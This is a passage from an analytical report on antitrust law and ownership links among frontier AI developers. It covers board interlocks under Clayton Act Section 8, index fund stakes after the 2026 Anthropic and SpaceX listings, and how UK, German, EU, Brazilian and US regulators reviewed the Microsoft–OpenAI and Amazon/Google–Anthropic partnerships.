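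In March 2025 the court refused to block OpenAI's alleged conduct while the case continued. xAI relied mainly on news articles, to which the court gave little weight, and couldn't produce a sworn statement from any investor. Its finance chief stated that a venture investor in OpenAI had declined to invest in xAI because of the condition. That would be evidence of influence if true, but the account was second-hand and xAI submitted it late. The court also noted that xAI had raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's investors. The court took no position on whether OpenAI's explanation was correct.

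The ruling did not settle the boycott claim. China Daily (2025) reported that the FTC and the Department of Justice had told the court in January 2025 that such claims can be viable. In May 2026, a jury rejected Musk's separate claim about OpenAI's charitable mission because he had brought it too late. According to Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, the verdict left the competition claims for a possible second phase. Swift did not expect the extensive testimony about how hard AI companies compete to make those claims easier to prove.

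OpenAI's investors didn't stay away from Anthropic for long, whatever OpenAI asked of them in 2024. Altimeter took part in OpenAI's October 2024 round and now owns shares in both companies. The term limiting investors' access to OpenAI's information may have had more effect. If OpenAI enforces it, an investor with an active role at both companies learns less about OpenAI than its shareholding would suggest. But passive investors in a rival can keep their access, and an investor that loses access still knows what it has already learned.

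### Index funds after the 2026 listings

The stock market listings of SpaceX in June 2026 and Anthropic in November brought in index funds as shareholders. An index fund buys the shares on a published list, generally in proportion to each company's weight in the index. Its managers don't decide whether a company is a good investment, and if two competitors are on the list, the fund must own both.

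Large companies used to wait months to join the main indexes, but several index providers changed their rules in 2026, before SpaceX went public, to admit them sooner. The Nasdaq-100, which covers the 100 largest non-financial companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, now requires only 15 trading days on the market, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). Anthropic will join the index before trading opens on 21 December.

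SpaceX joined the Nasdaq-100 less than a month after its debut and the Russell 1000, a broader index of large American companies, after about a week. Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) says Anthropic is likely to join the Russell 1000 on 11 December. Anthropic's wait is slightly longer only because its debut fell close to the indexes' regular December reviews.

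Funds that track the S&P 500 will have to wait longer to hold Anthropic, because one of the index's rules could keep the company out for at least 12 months (Terzo, 2026, *He Wants Anthropic in His S&P 500 401(k)*).

From 21 December, a Nasdaq-100 fund will own shares in Anthropic, Meta, SpaceX and Google's parent company, Alphabet. That covers four of the five best-known frontier developers. The fund will also have an indirect interest in the fifth, OpenAI, through its shares in Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Index funds have owned shares in Alphabet and Meta for years, but AI is only part of those businesses, as it is of SpaceX. Anthropic is the first company in the group whose value depends almost entirely on its AI models. OpenAI may go public in 2027.

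Analysts disagree about how many Anthropic shares the funds will have to buy:

- Market estimates cited in Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) put purchases by Nasdaq-100 funds at about $6 billion, including $4.5 billion by a single fund, Invesco QQQ.
- JPMorgan expects more than $12 billion from the same group of funds, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Feeding the Geese Again*.
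- The bank Berenberg counted funds that follow other major indexes as well, and estimated that purchases could exceed $19 billion in the first month.
- The research firm Intropic put the purchases at 29% of the shares sold in the public offering, which is roughly 2% of the company.

All of these would leave index funds with far less of Anthropic than Amazon or Google owns. The funds' share will probably grow as early investors sell to the public and more indexes add the company. The shares the funds buy on the market are Class A shares, which carry votes, unlike those Amazon and Google own. The founders' 50.1% still limits what those votes can achieve.

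Large American fund managers must publish their holdings of listed shares after each quarter, and these reports cover SpaceX but not yet Anthropic. For instance, *SpaceX $SPCX Shares Newly Purchased by ProShare Advisors LLC* (Johansen, 2026) reports that ProShare Advisors bought 4.1 million SpaceX shares, worth about $625 million, in the third quarter of 2026. That is less than 0.1% of SpaceX. Anthropic went public after the quarter ended, so the first full set of reports on its shareholders, due in February 2027, will cover holdings at 31 December.

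Investors who choose their own shares may end up with portfolios similar to those of index funds. When Anthropic filed its first confidential papers in June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicted that most institutional investors would buy shares in all the big AI companies. These investors could still sell their shares in one developer and keep those in another, which an index fund generally can't do. If an index fund objects to how Anthropic behaves, it has to use its votes or talk to the managers.

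## Can one person serve or advise two competing developers?

An investor that wants more influence than its shares provide can ask for a board seat. In the United States, Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 competition law, bars anyone from being a director or officer of two competing developers at once, unless the companies are small or their businesses overlap little. The law is less clear about two partners of one investment firm who join the boards of different developers, and it doesn't cover people who only advise.

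### What Section 8 prohibits

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025), a court filing discussed below, sets out the main conditions. The dollar figures here are for 2026, and the FTC adjusts them each year.

1. The person must be a director or officer of both companies at the same time. The finance chief of one developer can't sit on another's board, for example.
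2. The companies must compete, at least in part. They do if an agreement between them to stop competing would break antitrust law. OpenAI and Anthropic would meet this test, because they could not lawfully divide their customers between them. A supplier and its customer don't compete merely because they trade, so a chip maker's executive could join a developer's board.
3. Each company must have more than $54,402,000 in capital, surplus and undivided profits, which is roughly its net worth.
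4. The overlap in sales must be large enough. The companies are exempt if either one's competing sales are below $5,440,200 or below 2% of its own total sales. They are also exempt if the competing sales of each are below 4% of its total.

The 2% exemption is generous to very large companies. One with $300 billion in annual sales could sell almost $6 billion of AI services in competition with a developer and still share a director with it, even if those services threatened the developer's entire business. *Anticompetitive Directors*, a 2025 Columbia Law Review article by Miles, Lemley and Van Loo, points out that Section 8 covers only companies that already earn revenue in the same market, so a laboratory with no sales is also exempt. If two companies start to compete after a director takes office, the director generally has a year to leave one of the boards.

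A plaintiff doesn't have to prove that a shared director raised a price or passed on a secret. In *TRW v. FTC* (1981), a federal appeals court held that Section 8 is meant to remove the temptation before any harm occurs. Boards meet in private, and a company that quietly drops a competing project leaves little evidence of why. In *The $17 billion DoorDash-Instacart deal puts a spotlight on a16z* (Garfinkle, 2026), Mark Lemley says that directors with duties to two rivals "don't want to encourage one company to do anything that would hurt the other". Two other appeals courts have doubted, in passing, whether the rule is this strict, but Miles and colleagues think both were wrong.

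Usually the only penalty is that the director gives up one of the seats. Eric Schmidt, then chief executive of Google, left Apple's board in 2009 after the FTC objected. The government brought fewer than 25 cases in the law's first fifty years, but it became much more active in 2022. By January 2025 it had ended or prevented interlocks involving at least two dozen companies within a few years.

### Observers, deputies and partnerships

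Board observers have no vote, so a literal reading of "director" excludes them. FTC commissioners Slaughter and Chopra objected to that reading. Cadwalader's *Board Observers Are Subject to the Antitrust Laws’ Prohibition on Interlocking Directorates* quotes them: "While they don't have a vote, they certainly have a say." Observers often join confidential discussions about strategy and can argue for the outcome they want.

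In their 2025 filing, the Justice Department and the FTC argued only that an observer may count as a director in some circumstances, such as when a company sends one to a meeting that Section 8 would otherwise bar it from attending. In December 2024, under pressure from the Justice Department, the Chinese technology company Tencent removed two directors from the board of the games company Epic and gave up its unilateral right to appoint directors or observers there.

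An investment firm can also place different people on the boards of two rivals. Under a theory called deputisation, the firm itself counts as a director of both companies if its partners sit there on its behalf. In the 1970s, a court considering a bank whose employees sat on two boards called this a "novel theory" and said the answer depended on how far the bank controlled them. In 2003, a federal court in New York let a deputisation claim against the investment firm Oaktree go ahead. The Supreme Court has never settled the question.

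Whether a partner acts as the fund's deputy therefore depends largely on the facts of the appointment. If the fund has a contractual right to a board seat, chooses who fills it and expects a report after each meeting, its partner looks like a deputy. A partner whom the company picked for personal expertise, and who tells the fund nothing, looks more like an independent director.

Section 8 also refers to "corporations", a word that could exclude partnerships and limited liability companies. The FTC rejected that reading in a 2023 settlement involving the gas producer EQT, but a settlement doesn't bind the courts. The question now matters less for the largest developers, since Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and so is OpenAI's main business.

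Before OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, its board belonged to a non-profit corporation, while for-profit subsidiaries ran the business. That structure mattered because courts disagree about whether a parent company competes with its subsidiaries' rivals. According to Miles and colleagues, one appeals court refused to adopt a general rule that parents do, while another looked at how much control the parent had.

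### Reid Hoffman and Microsoft's observer

Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist at Greylock, joined Microsoft's board in 2017. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, he also sat on OpenAI's board from March 2018 to March 2023.

Whether Microsoft and OpenAI competed in those years is debatable. OpenAI was mainly a research organisation at first, and Microsoft became its investor and cloud supplier in 2019. By early 2023 both were selling access to language models, but these were largely the same models, because Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's technology.

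Even if Microsoft and OpenAI did compete, the 2% exemption may have protected Hoffman. Microsoft's sales were about $198 billion in the year to June 2022, so it would have needed almost $4 billion of sales in competition with OpenAI to exceed the limit. That seems unlikely so soon after the launch of ChatGPT. No agency had brought a case by the time Hoffman left OpenAI's board.

By then Hoffman had another tie to a Microsoft competitor. Fortune (2023) reported that he had co-founded Inflection AI the year before. Inflection's personal assistant, Pi, competed with Microsoft's Copilot, and the company was developing language models to rival OpenAI's. Corporate governance experts told Fortune that some of Silicon Valley's most powerful directors should step down over conflicts of this kind.

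Inflection and Microsoft were clearer rivals than OpenAI and Microsoft were in 2018, but Section 8 still might not have applied. Founding a company doesn't make someone a director or officer. Inflection offered Pi for free, so its competing sales may have been below the dollar limit. Because the law measures competition by revenue, it can fail to cover companies that consider each other serious competitors. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff, which largely ended the rivalry.

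Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft executive, became a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board in November 2023. In July 2024, Microsoft's annual report listed OpenAI among its competitors in AI. Microsoft gave up the observer seat that month. Apple had reportedly been due to get a similar seat but never took it.

Templeton's role raised two of the disputed questions. She wasn't formally a director of OpenAI, and Microsoft would have broken the law only if she attended as its agent. It would probably have been easier to prove that she was Microsoft's agent, since she was its employee and Microsoft regarded the seat as its own to give up.

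### The claim in *Musk v. OpenAI*

In November 2024, Elon Musk and xAI added Hoffman and Templeton as defendants in their lawsuit against OpenAI, along with a Section 8 claim. They asked the court to ban further interlocks between Microsoft and OpenAI, and to stop either company from benefiting from confidential information it had gained through earlier ones. OpenAI replied that there was nothing left to decide because Hoffman and Templeton had both left.

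The Justice Department and the FTC filed their statement of interest on 10 January 2025, ten days before the Trump administration took office. They took no position on the facts but argued that a director's resignation doesn't automatically end a case. In *TRW*, the appeals court let the FTC's case continue even though a director had resigned and sworn to avoid such seats in future. The agencies added that confidential information can distort competition for as long as a rival has it and it remains sensitive.

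BCLP's *Disconnecting Companies* (2025), a law firm's briefing, called the filing a "late push" to widen liability. But Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who became the FTC's chair later that month, agreed with the decision to file (*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025).

In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the Section 8 claim because the plaintiffs had brought it after the conduct it challenged had stopped. A defendant who stops only after being sued must show that the conduct won't happen again, but if the conduct stopped before the claim, the plaintiff must show that it is still causing harm or is likely to resume. Templeton had left four months before Musk and xAI made the claim, and Hoffman more than a year and a half before. Musk's original complaint came within a month of Templeton's departure, but it didn't mention interlocks.

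The plaintiffs pointed to interviews in which Hoffman seemed unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board. Gonzalez Rogers did not accept this as evidence that he would return. The plaintiffs also argued that Microsoft had given up its seat only because regulators were suspicious, but offered no concrete evidence of that either.

The judge did not decide whether Microsoft and OpenAI had competed or whether an observer counts as a director. The ruling makes it hard for a private plaintiff to get an injunction over an interlock that ended before the lawsuit, so a company can often avoid such a case by ending the interlock before anyone sues. MLex's *Musk calls dismissal of Microsoft defendants from OpenAI litigation 'unwarranted'* (2025) reports that Musk was still pursuing claims against Hoffman and Templeton that April under California's unfair competition law, and that both had asked the court to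 drop them from the case.

### Two partners on rival boards

The Justice Department is now testing the deputisation theory against the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Andreessen Horowitz focus of DOJ probe over board directors* (Sisco and Mascarenhas, 2026) reported in August that the department had been investigating the firm for nearly a year. Co-founder Ben Horowitz is a director of Databricks, and partner Martin Casado is a director of Fivetran. Both companies help businesses collect and analyse data. According to *Fed probe of a16z cuts to core of venture capital* (Axios, 2026), they compete in some areas and work together in others.

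Casado was also on the board of a similar company, dbt Labs, which Fivetran bought in June 2026. The Justice Department cleared that purchase without conditions. It has made no final decision about Andreessen Horowitz, and the investigation could end without action. According to Sisco and Mascarenhas, the firm could challenge the theory because two different people hold the seats.

Andreessen Horowitz has also backed OpenAI and SpaceX, and its other co-founder, Marc Andreessen, was on Meta's board in 2023. Neither investment creates an interlock with Meta, because owning a company's shares does not by itself put an investor on its board. Section 8 could apply if a partner of the firm joined the board of OpenAI or SpaceX while Andreessen was still on Meta's.

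Adebayo Ogunlesi's position at OpenAI is lawful for a similar reason. He joined OpenAI's board in January 2025 while he was also a director of BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. BlackRock does not compete with OpenAI, although its funds have bought shares in Anthropic, which does. The arrangement could violate the law only if BlackRock had its own representative on Anthropic's board and a court found that Ogunlesi represented BlackRock at OpenAI.

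Ogunlesi's roles at OpenAI and BlackRock could still create a conflict. As an OpenAI director, he may learn things that would help someone value Anthropic, and BlackRock gains if its Anthropic shares rise. But this conflict is only a possibility, and BlackRock's clients would receive most of any gain because it mostly invests their money.

Investors have so far had few chances to put partners on the boards of both OpenAI and Anthropic, because OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust and founders largely decide who joins. The risk of deputisation is therefore greater at smaller developers, where a large investor can more easily demand a board seat.

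### How common are these interlocks?

Miles and colleagues measured the practice using PitchBook data on 75,028 companies with an office in North America. PitchBook lists each company's directors, their other jobs and the company's competitors. The researchers counted cases in which one person sat on the boards of two competitors, and cases in which two people from the same investor each sat on one of the two boards.

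| Kind of interlock | Interlocks | Companies involved | Share of all companies | Share of companies with five or more known directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person | 1,777 | 2,309 | 3.1% | 8.1% |
| Two people from one investor | 4,632 | 2,927 | 3.9% | 9.9% |
| Either | 6,409 | 4,018 | 5.4% | 13.4% |

The last column is probably more accurate, since PitchBook's lists of directors are often incomplete. Among information technology companies with at least five known directors, 16.9% had some kind of interlock.

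These are not all violations, because some of the companies are too small for Section 8 to apply and the data include advisory board members and observers. Two companies also counted as competitors if PitchBook listed either as a competitor of the other, so a startup could count as Google's competitor even if Google was unaware of it. Some interlocks linked a parent company to its own subsidiary, which is legal, but leaving out majority-owned subsidiaries lowered the 13.4% figure only to 12.9%.

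Miles and colleagues argue that many of these directors have a financial reason to discourage competition, because their funds own shares in both companies. According to the article's introduction, about 65% of interlocking directors lead funds invested in the companies, but the article's detailed breakdown supports a smaller number. In 44.8% of the same-person interlocks, the director worked for an investor in at least one of the two companies, and in 36% the investor had backed both.

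The timing suggests that investors often obtain these seats as part of a deal. In 65.7% of cases with complete records, the fund invested before its employee joined the board or on the same day. In another 25.3%, it invested later, typically about six months after the appointment. Miles and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether any director held back competition or whether investors told directors to do so.

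### The DoorDash and Instacart deal

A takeover in food delivery may test the theory more publicly. DoorDash agreed in October 2026 to buy its rival Instacart for about $17 billion. Alfred Lin, a partner at Sequoia Capital, is a director of DoorDash, and Ravi Gupta, another Sequoia partner, is Instacart's lead independent director. Sequoia has also invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a ruling on its partners' seats on the two delivery companies' boards would affect what it could do in AI.

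This case is simpler because DoorDash and Instacart are more obvious rivals than Databricks and Fivetran. They discussed a merger in 2021 but dropped it over antitrust concerns. If their competing sales exceed the exemption limits, as seems likely for companies of this size, the main question under Section 8 is whether Lin and Gupta act for Sequoia.

Lemley told Garfinkle that shared directors might also encourage rivals to merge, ending their competition. According to secwatch.observer's *DoorDash to acquire Maplebear (Instacart)* (2026), an automated summary of Instacart's filing, Sequoia has signed an agreement to support DoorDash's acquisition of Instacart. The agreement shows that Sequoia wants the merger, but not that its partners brought the companies together. DoorDash is offering 26% more than Instacart's share price before news of the talks, which gives any shareholder a reason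 to vote for it.

Reuters reported in November that the Justice Department would review the purchase. That review falls under merger law and could end without a decision on the Sequoia seats. If the merger goes ahead, DoorDash and Instacart will no longer be rivals and the interlock will end. If it fails, Lin or Gupta could resign.

### Scarce directors and firewalls

The best argument for tolerating some interlocks is that few people understand a new industry. Miles and colleagues cite research by Eldar and Grennan, who found that startups with more venture capitalists on their boards grew faster and were more often sold or listed successfully. The link was stronger when those directors served on several boards. This may be partly because good startups attract sought-after directors, but the directors' advice could well be valuable. Axios warns that if the Justice Department applied Section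 8 to venture capital, investors might take even fewer board seats.

Miles and colleagues accept that the benefits may outweigh the risks for early-stage companies in fields with very few experts. Frontier AI has few experts, but its leading companies are no longer early-stage. A developer worth more than $1 trillion should be able to find a director who doesn't sit on a rival's board. The shortage of experts is a better justification for a young company that needs a particular engineer's judgement than for a fund that wants a seat to protect its investment.

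A firewall is a set of rules that keeps confidential information away from people with a conflict. A director might stay out of every discussion of a competitor and receive no papers about it. An investment firm could also forbid partners on rival boards to discuss those companies with each other. OpenAI similarly limits what active investors in its rivals can see.

Such rules can reduce leaks, but a fund with large stakes in two developers still gains if they avoid a price war, even if its partners share no information. Firewalls are also awkward for companies that compete in almost everything they do. A director of two frontier developers would have to leave the room for discussions of model releases, prices, hiring and computing contracts, and would have little left to contribute.

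If the same person sits on both boards, a firewall is no defence, because Section 8 doesn't require proof that anyone shared information. But a firewall could help a firm that has a different partner on each board. If the firm gives the partners no instructions and never sees what they learn, it has a stronger argument that they serve as individuals and not as its deputies.

### Why advisers are exempt

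Section 8 applies to directors and officers, and a paid adviser is normally neither. Directors vote on a company's plans and owe it legal duties of loyalty, while officers run its operations. An adviser makes recommendations that the company can ignore. One person can therefore be a paid adviser to two competing developers, as Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, became to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025.

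A person's job title doesn't always determine whether Section 8 applies. In 1991 a federal court refused to let a company avoid the law by calling its agents on a competitor's board something else. An adviser who attended every board meeting and took part in the board's decisions might also count as a director.

Other laws still apply to ordinary advisers. If one carried messages between two developers to help them agree on prices, the developers could be liable under the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The FTC can also act against unfair methods of competition that do not violate the Clayton Act, and it believes these can include passing confidential information between rivals. These laws require evidence of what the adviser or the companies did, whereas Section 8 requires only proof that someone held both positions.

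A developer protects itself mainly through the adviser's contract, which can require secrecy, forbid work for named competitors or require notice of any new client. These terms protect the developer's own interests, and it can waive them. If both developers are happy to share an adviser, neither has a reason to object on behalf of customers who might benefit from stronger competition.

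## Why has merger law left the minority stakes in place?

Competition authorities outside the United States have mostly left these stakes in place without deciding whether they harm competition. An authority can usually review a deal as a merger only if the investor gained enough influence and the companies' local sales were large enough. Most of the AI partnerships failed one of those tests. American law sets no minimum stake, but an agency has to prove probable harm in court, and none has brought such a case over these investments.

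### How large a stake has to be

| Place | Least influence that counts | Main other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Lasting control, meaning decisive influence over the company's strategy | Turnover above set levels |
| Germany | 25% of the shares, or less if the stake brings competitively significant influence | Turnover in Germany, or a high price and substantial operations there |
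| United Kingdom | Material influence over the company's policy | UK turnover or share of supply; a limit of four months |
| Brazil | 5% of a competitor, supplier or customer | Turnover in Brazil, unless the authority uses a special power |
| United States | Any shares | A probable and substantial loss of competition |

In the United States, Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids a company from buying "any part" of another's stock if doing so may substantially lessen competition. In 1957, the Supreme Court applied it to a minority stake held by du Pont, a chemicals company that had bought 23% of General Motors about forty years earlier and also sold it paint and fabrics. The court found that the shareholding had probably helped du Pont win those orders, and that the government could challenge the purchase decades later. Amazon and Google are in a broadly similar position, since both own part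 of Anthropic and supply it.

Section 7 of the Clayton Act exempts anyone who buys shares "solely for investment" and does not use them to reduce competition. An index fund can rely on this exemption more easily than a cloud company that competes with the developer it has invested in.

A separate law requires companies to notify the government of large purchases in advance, generally those above $133.9 million in 2026. It covers voting shares, so Amazon and Google don't have to report buying Anthropic stock that elects no directors. Buyers of up to 10% of a company's voting shares are also exempt if they will take no part in its business decisions. An exempt purchase can still violate Section 7, but the agencies may learn of it later, through the press.

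### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

*Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), is the most detailed official account of any of these partnerships. British law recognises three levels of control. An investor with material influence can affect a company's policy, one with de facto control can determine it, and one with a controlling interest has legal control. The CMA can review a deal that moves an investor from one level to the next.

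The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since its first investment in 2019, and Microsoft agreed. But the CMA had decided not to investigate in 2019, when OpenAI sold nothing in the UK, and by 2023 the deadline for doing so had long passed. Microsoft could therefore keep that level of influence indefinitely. The CMA could have reviewed the partnership only if Microsoft's influence had increased to de facto control.

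The CMA began looking for such a step in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and reinstated him within days. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to any OpenAI employee who wanted one, and the CMA thought he might not have returned without that support. But it described Microsoft as influencing these events, not driving them. The board gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice of the dismissal, and OpenAI's staff organised the petition for Altman's return.

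Internal documents revealed more about Microsoft's influence on OpenAI's ordinary business. The CMA found instances in which Microsoft had "used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to exert considerable influence" over commercial policy. Microsoft could also apply pressure through its control of OpenAI's computing supply and its licence to OpenAI's technology. In 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, but the CMA redacted much of the surrounding evidence, so the public can't tell whether Microsoft stopped it.

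During the investigation, OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control over it. But in September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in relation to five "critical inputs", and it later gave examples of how Microsoft had used these potential levers. The two companies were changing their terms around this time, so OpenAI had a reason to emphasise Microsoft's power. However, the CMA also relied on documents from both companies that predated the investigation. Its findings are evidence that Microsoft acted on its ties, the second of the three grades set out at the start of this report, but not that prices or products changed as a result.

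On the other side, OpenAI had raised money from new investors, made a deal with Apple and, in January 2025, gained permission to buy some computing elsewhere. The CMA formally launched its inquiry on 4 March 2025 and reached its decision the next day, according to its case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*. It had done most of the work over the previous fifteen months, while the companies were still rewriting the contracts under investigation. It concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but not control, and that the CMA had no power to review the partnership.

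Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, warned against reading the decision as a "clean bill of health", according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*. The campaign group Foxglove said the decision showed that the CMA had been "defanged", a reference to the government's demand that regulators do more for economic growth. It is unclear from the published reasoning whether that pressure affected the decision. The CMA acknowledged that no clear line separates a high degree of influence from control, which left it considerable room for judgement.

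### Deals that came too early or were too small

The UK authority reached the same result for Amazon and Anthropic in September 2024 for a simpler reason. Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million, the threshold at the time, and the companies together did not supply 25% of any category of goods or services, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s CMA Decides Amazon-Anthropic Partnership Won’t Lessen Competition in AI*. Despite that headline, the authority did not have to decide whether the partnership would lessen competition.

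The Competition and Markets Authority also did not have to decide how much influence Amazon had over Anthropic. Ramirez-Camara explained in *The Competition and Markets Authority ended its investigation of Amazon and Anthropic* that Amazon held consultation rights, which let it ask about and advise on Anthropic's most important business decisions. Amazon also had first-notification rights. In another case, these rights might have counted towards material influence.

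Google's partnership with Anthropic failed a different test, because the CMA found in November 2024 that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic's policy. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA also accepted that Microsoft had not gained such influence over the French developer Mistral. However, the CMA used that case to explain how computing contracts could create influence without a large shareholding.

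Anthropic is now far larger, but its growth alone doesn't reopen these cases. The CMA could review a later deal only if it gave Google or Amazon a level of influence that the investor did not already have, and the CMA would normally have four months to act.

Microsoft also avoided merger review in Germany because of timing. The Federal Cartel Office concluded in November 2023 that Microsoft had probably gained competitively significant influence over OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI did not yet have substantial operations in Germany. It did not consider Microsoft's later investments a new merger, but left open the possibility of a review if Microsoft's influence increased.

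The European Commission ended its own examination in 2024, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft’s AI deal*. The Commission's test is the hardest to meet because an investor must gain lasting control, and the Commission did not think Microsoft had. A stake like Google's in Anthropic, which carries no votes and no board seats, is even further from meeting that test.

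### Brazil's wider power

Brazil's competition authority, CADE, came closest to examining an AI partnership as a whole. It can treat a 5% stake as a merger if the investor and the company compete or trade with each other. Article 88(7) of the competition law also lets it call in deals too small for compulsory notification.

On 13 May 2026 CADE closed its case on Microsoft and Mistral because Microsoft held less than 5% of Mistral, had not gained control and showed no sign of harming competition. That day it also closed its cases on Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai and Google's agreement with the chatbot company Character.AI, and opened investigations into Google's deals with Windsurf and Hume AI.

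CADE used Article 88(7) to give Microsoft and Inflection 30 days to notify it of a 2024 deal in which Microsoft hired Inflection's staff and licensed its technology. José Levi, the commissioner in charge, reasoned that skilled people and intellectual property are often a start-up's main assets, so the deal had the economic logic of an ordinary takeover. CADE then cleared the deal without restrictions in July, according to MLex's *Brazil clears Microsoft-Inflection AI deal after Tribunal required notification*.

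The same authority had been investigating Amazon's stake in Anthropic since October 2024. In July 2026 it asked whether investment, cloud commitments and infrastructure deals together gave Amazon more influence than an ordinary minority shareholder would have, according to MLex's *Brazil antitrust regulator probes Amazon-Anthropic ties*. The CMA never had to answer that question for Amazon.

Amazon replied that it and Anthropic had no joint decision-making, shared governance or common enterprise, according to MLex's *Amazon says Anthropic deals don't involve joint decision-making, shared risks*. InfoMoney's *Cade arquiva investigação sobre parceria Amazon-Anthropic para IA generativa* (2026) reported that CADE closed the case on 23 September. The commissioner in charge found that Amazon had not been required to notify CADE of the investments, according to Correio do Povo's *Cade arquiva investigação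 sobre parceria Amazon-Anthropic para desenvolvimento de IA generativa*. That finding does not settle how much influence Amazon has over Anthropic.

### The FTC study and the Google search case

American agencies have examined the cloud partnerships but have not challenged them. The FTC (2025) published its staff study on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. Besides the access to confidential information described earlier, the staff found that the cloud companies had received rights to be consulted and, in some cases, rights of control or exclusivity, which varied by partnership. Developers also had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's own cloud service.

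Jing, a former FTC employee who worked on the study, argues that the spending commitments amount in practice to tying, which means selling one thing on condition that the customer buys another. A smaller cloud company might offer equally good computing but be unable to invest billions in its customer. Jing, who discloses shares in Nvidia and Microsoft, adds that OpenAI threatened antitrust action over the terms of its cloud spending. OpenAI has since signed a cloud deal with Amazon, so at least some of the exclusivity ended without a ruling.

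The FTC staff also warned that the partnerships could limit other companies' access to chips and engineers and make it costly for developers to change suppliers. *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, August 2026) lists the FTC study and a Senate inquiry into Nvidia's agreement with the chip company Groq in its survey of the official response, but no American case against a stake in a frontier developer.

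Google came closer to losing its Anthropic shares in a case about search engines. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. That November, the Justice Department proposed remedies that included a ban on owning any part of a company whose AI products compete with search, which would have forced Google to sell its stake in Anthropic.

Anthropic objected that a forced sale would make it harder to raise money and weaken it as a competitor to Google. In March 2025 the Justice Department dropped its demand for a sale, citing evidence from AI companies about unintended consequences, and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. Mehta's September 2025 remedies ruling restricted Google's distribution contracts and required it to share some search data, but did not order it to sell its Anthropic stake. Because nobody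 was still asking for a sale, the court didn't decide whether the stake reduced competition.

The department's retreat showed a practical difficulty with challenging these stakes. An investor with a conflict of interest may also provide much of the capital that keeps a rival in the market, so forcing a sale could weaken the company it was meant to make more independent. That risk has shrunk since Anthropic's stock market debut.

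### The coal case, *Texas v. BlackRock*

The main court test of common ownership concerns coal. In November 2024 a group of states led by Texas sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest managers of index funds. All three held shares in the same eight coal companies (Farah, 2026, *Texas reaches $30M settlement in coal suit against Vanguard*). The states allege that the managers used those shares to make the companies produce less coal, and that this raised energy prices.

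The theory depends on what the managers did with their shares. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025), the states pointed to four kinds of conduct:

- The managers joined climate initiatives.
- They made similar public commitments.
- They discussed those goals with the coal companies' executives.
- They voted in similar ways on disclosure.

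The managers asked the court to dismiss the case. In May 2025 the Justice Department and the FTC filed a statement supporting the states' reading of the law. The agencies argued that the "solely for investment" exemption does not protect an investor that uses its shares to reduce competition, even if its funds are otherwise passive. They also distinguished the alleged campaign from ordinary index investing.

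On 1 August Judge Jeremy Kernodle let most of the case continue, including the Section 7 claim that the managers had used their shares together to reduce competition. He dismissed some claims under state law but found enough circumstantial evidence to suggest an agreement among the managers (ThinkAdvisor, 2025). At this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, as Kernodle wrote (quoted in ESG Dive). The ruling therefore lets the plaintiffs argue their theory in court, but they have not yet proved that the managers agreed on anything or caused coal output to fall.

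Vanguard settled on 26 February 2026 for $29.5 million and accepted the agreement's "Passivity Commitments". NYU Stern's *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026) describes these commitments, which include not selling shares, or threatening to, as a way of changing a company's behaviour. Vanguard called the case a "distraction" in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Texas Says Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million* (2026). The payment is poor evidence of what Vanguard did, because a company may settle a weak claim to avoid the cost of a trial.

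BlackRock and State Street continued to contest the case. On 16 March they asked the court for a partial ruling in their favour based only on the written pleadings, according to the case record in the Climate Litigation Database.

### Why index funds' AI shares would be harder to attack

A similar lawsuit over AI would lack the conduct at the centre of the coal case, since index funds buy rival developers' shares automatically. Nobody has produced a joint pledge by fund managers to restrict the supply of AI models, or a record of meetings in which they pressed developers to do so. Without such evidence, the exemption for investors would probably protect the fund managers.

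The managers also have little voting power over the AI developers. Founders hold most of the general vote at Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. A plaintiff would have to explain how a fund with a few per cent of the votes could make any of these companies compete less. The states have an easier case to make about the coal companies, where the three managers were among the largest shareholders and no founder could outvote them.

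Falling output would also be hard to find. The coal industry was shrinking, whereas AI developers have been expanding their computing capacity and releasing new models rapidly. Output could still have grown faster with different owners, but a court would need some way to measure the difference.

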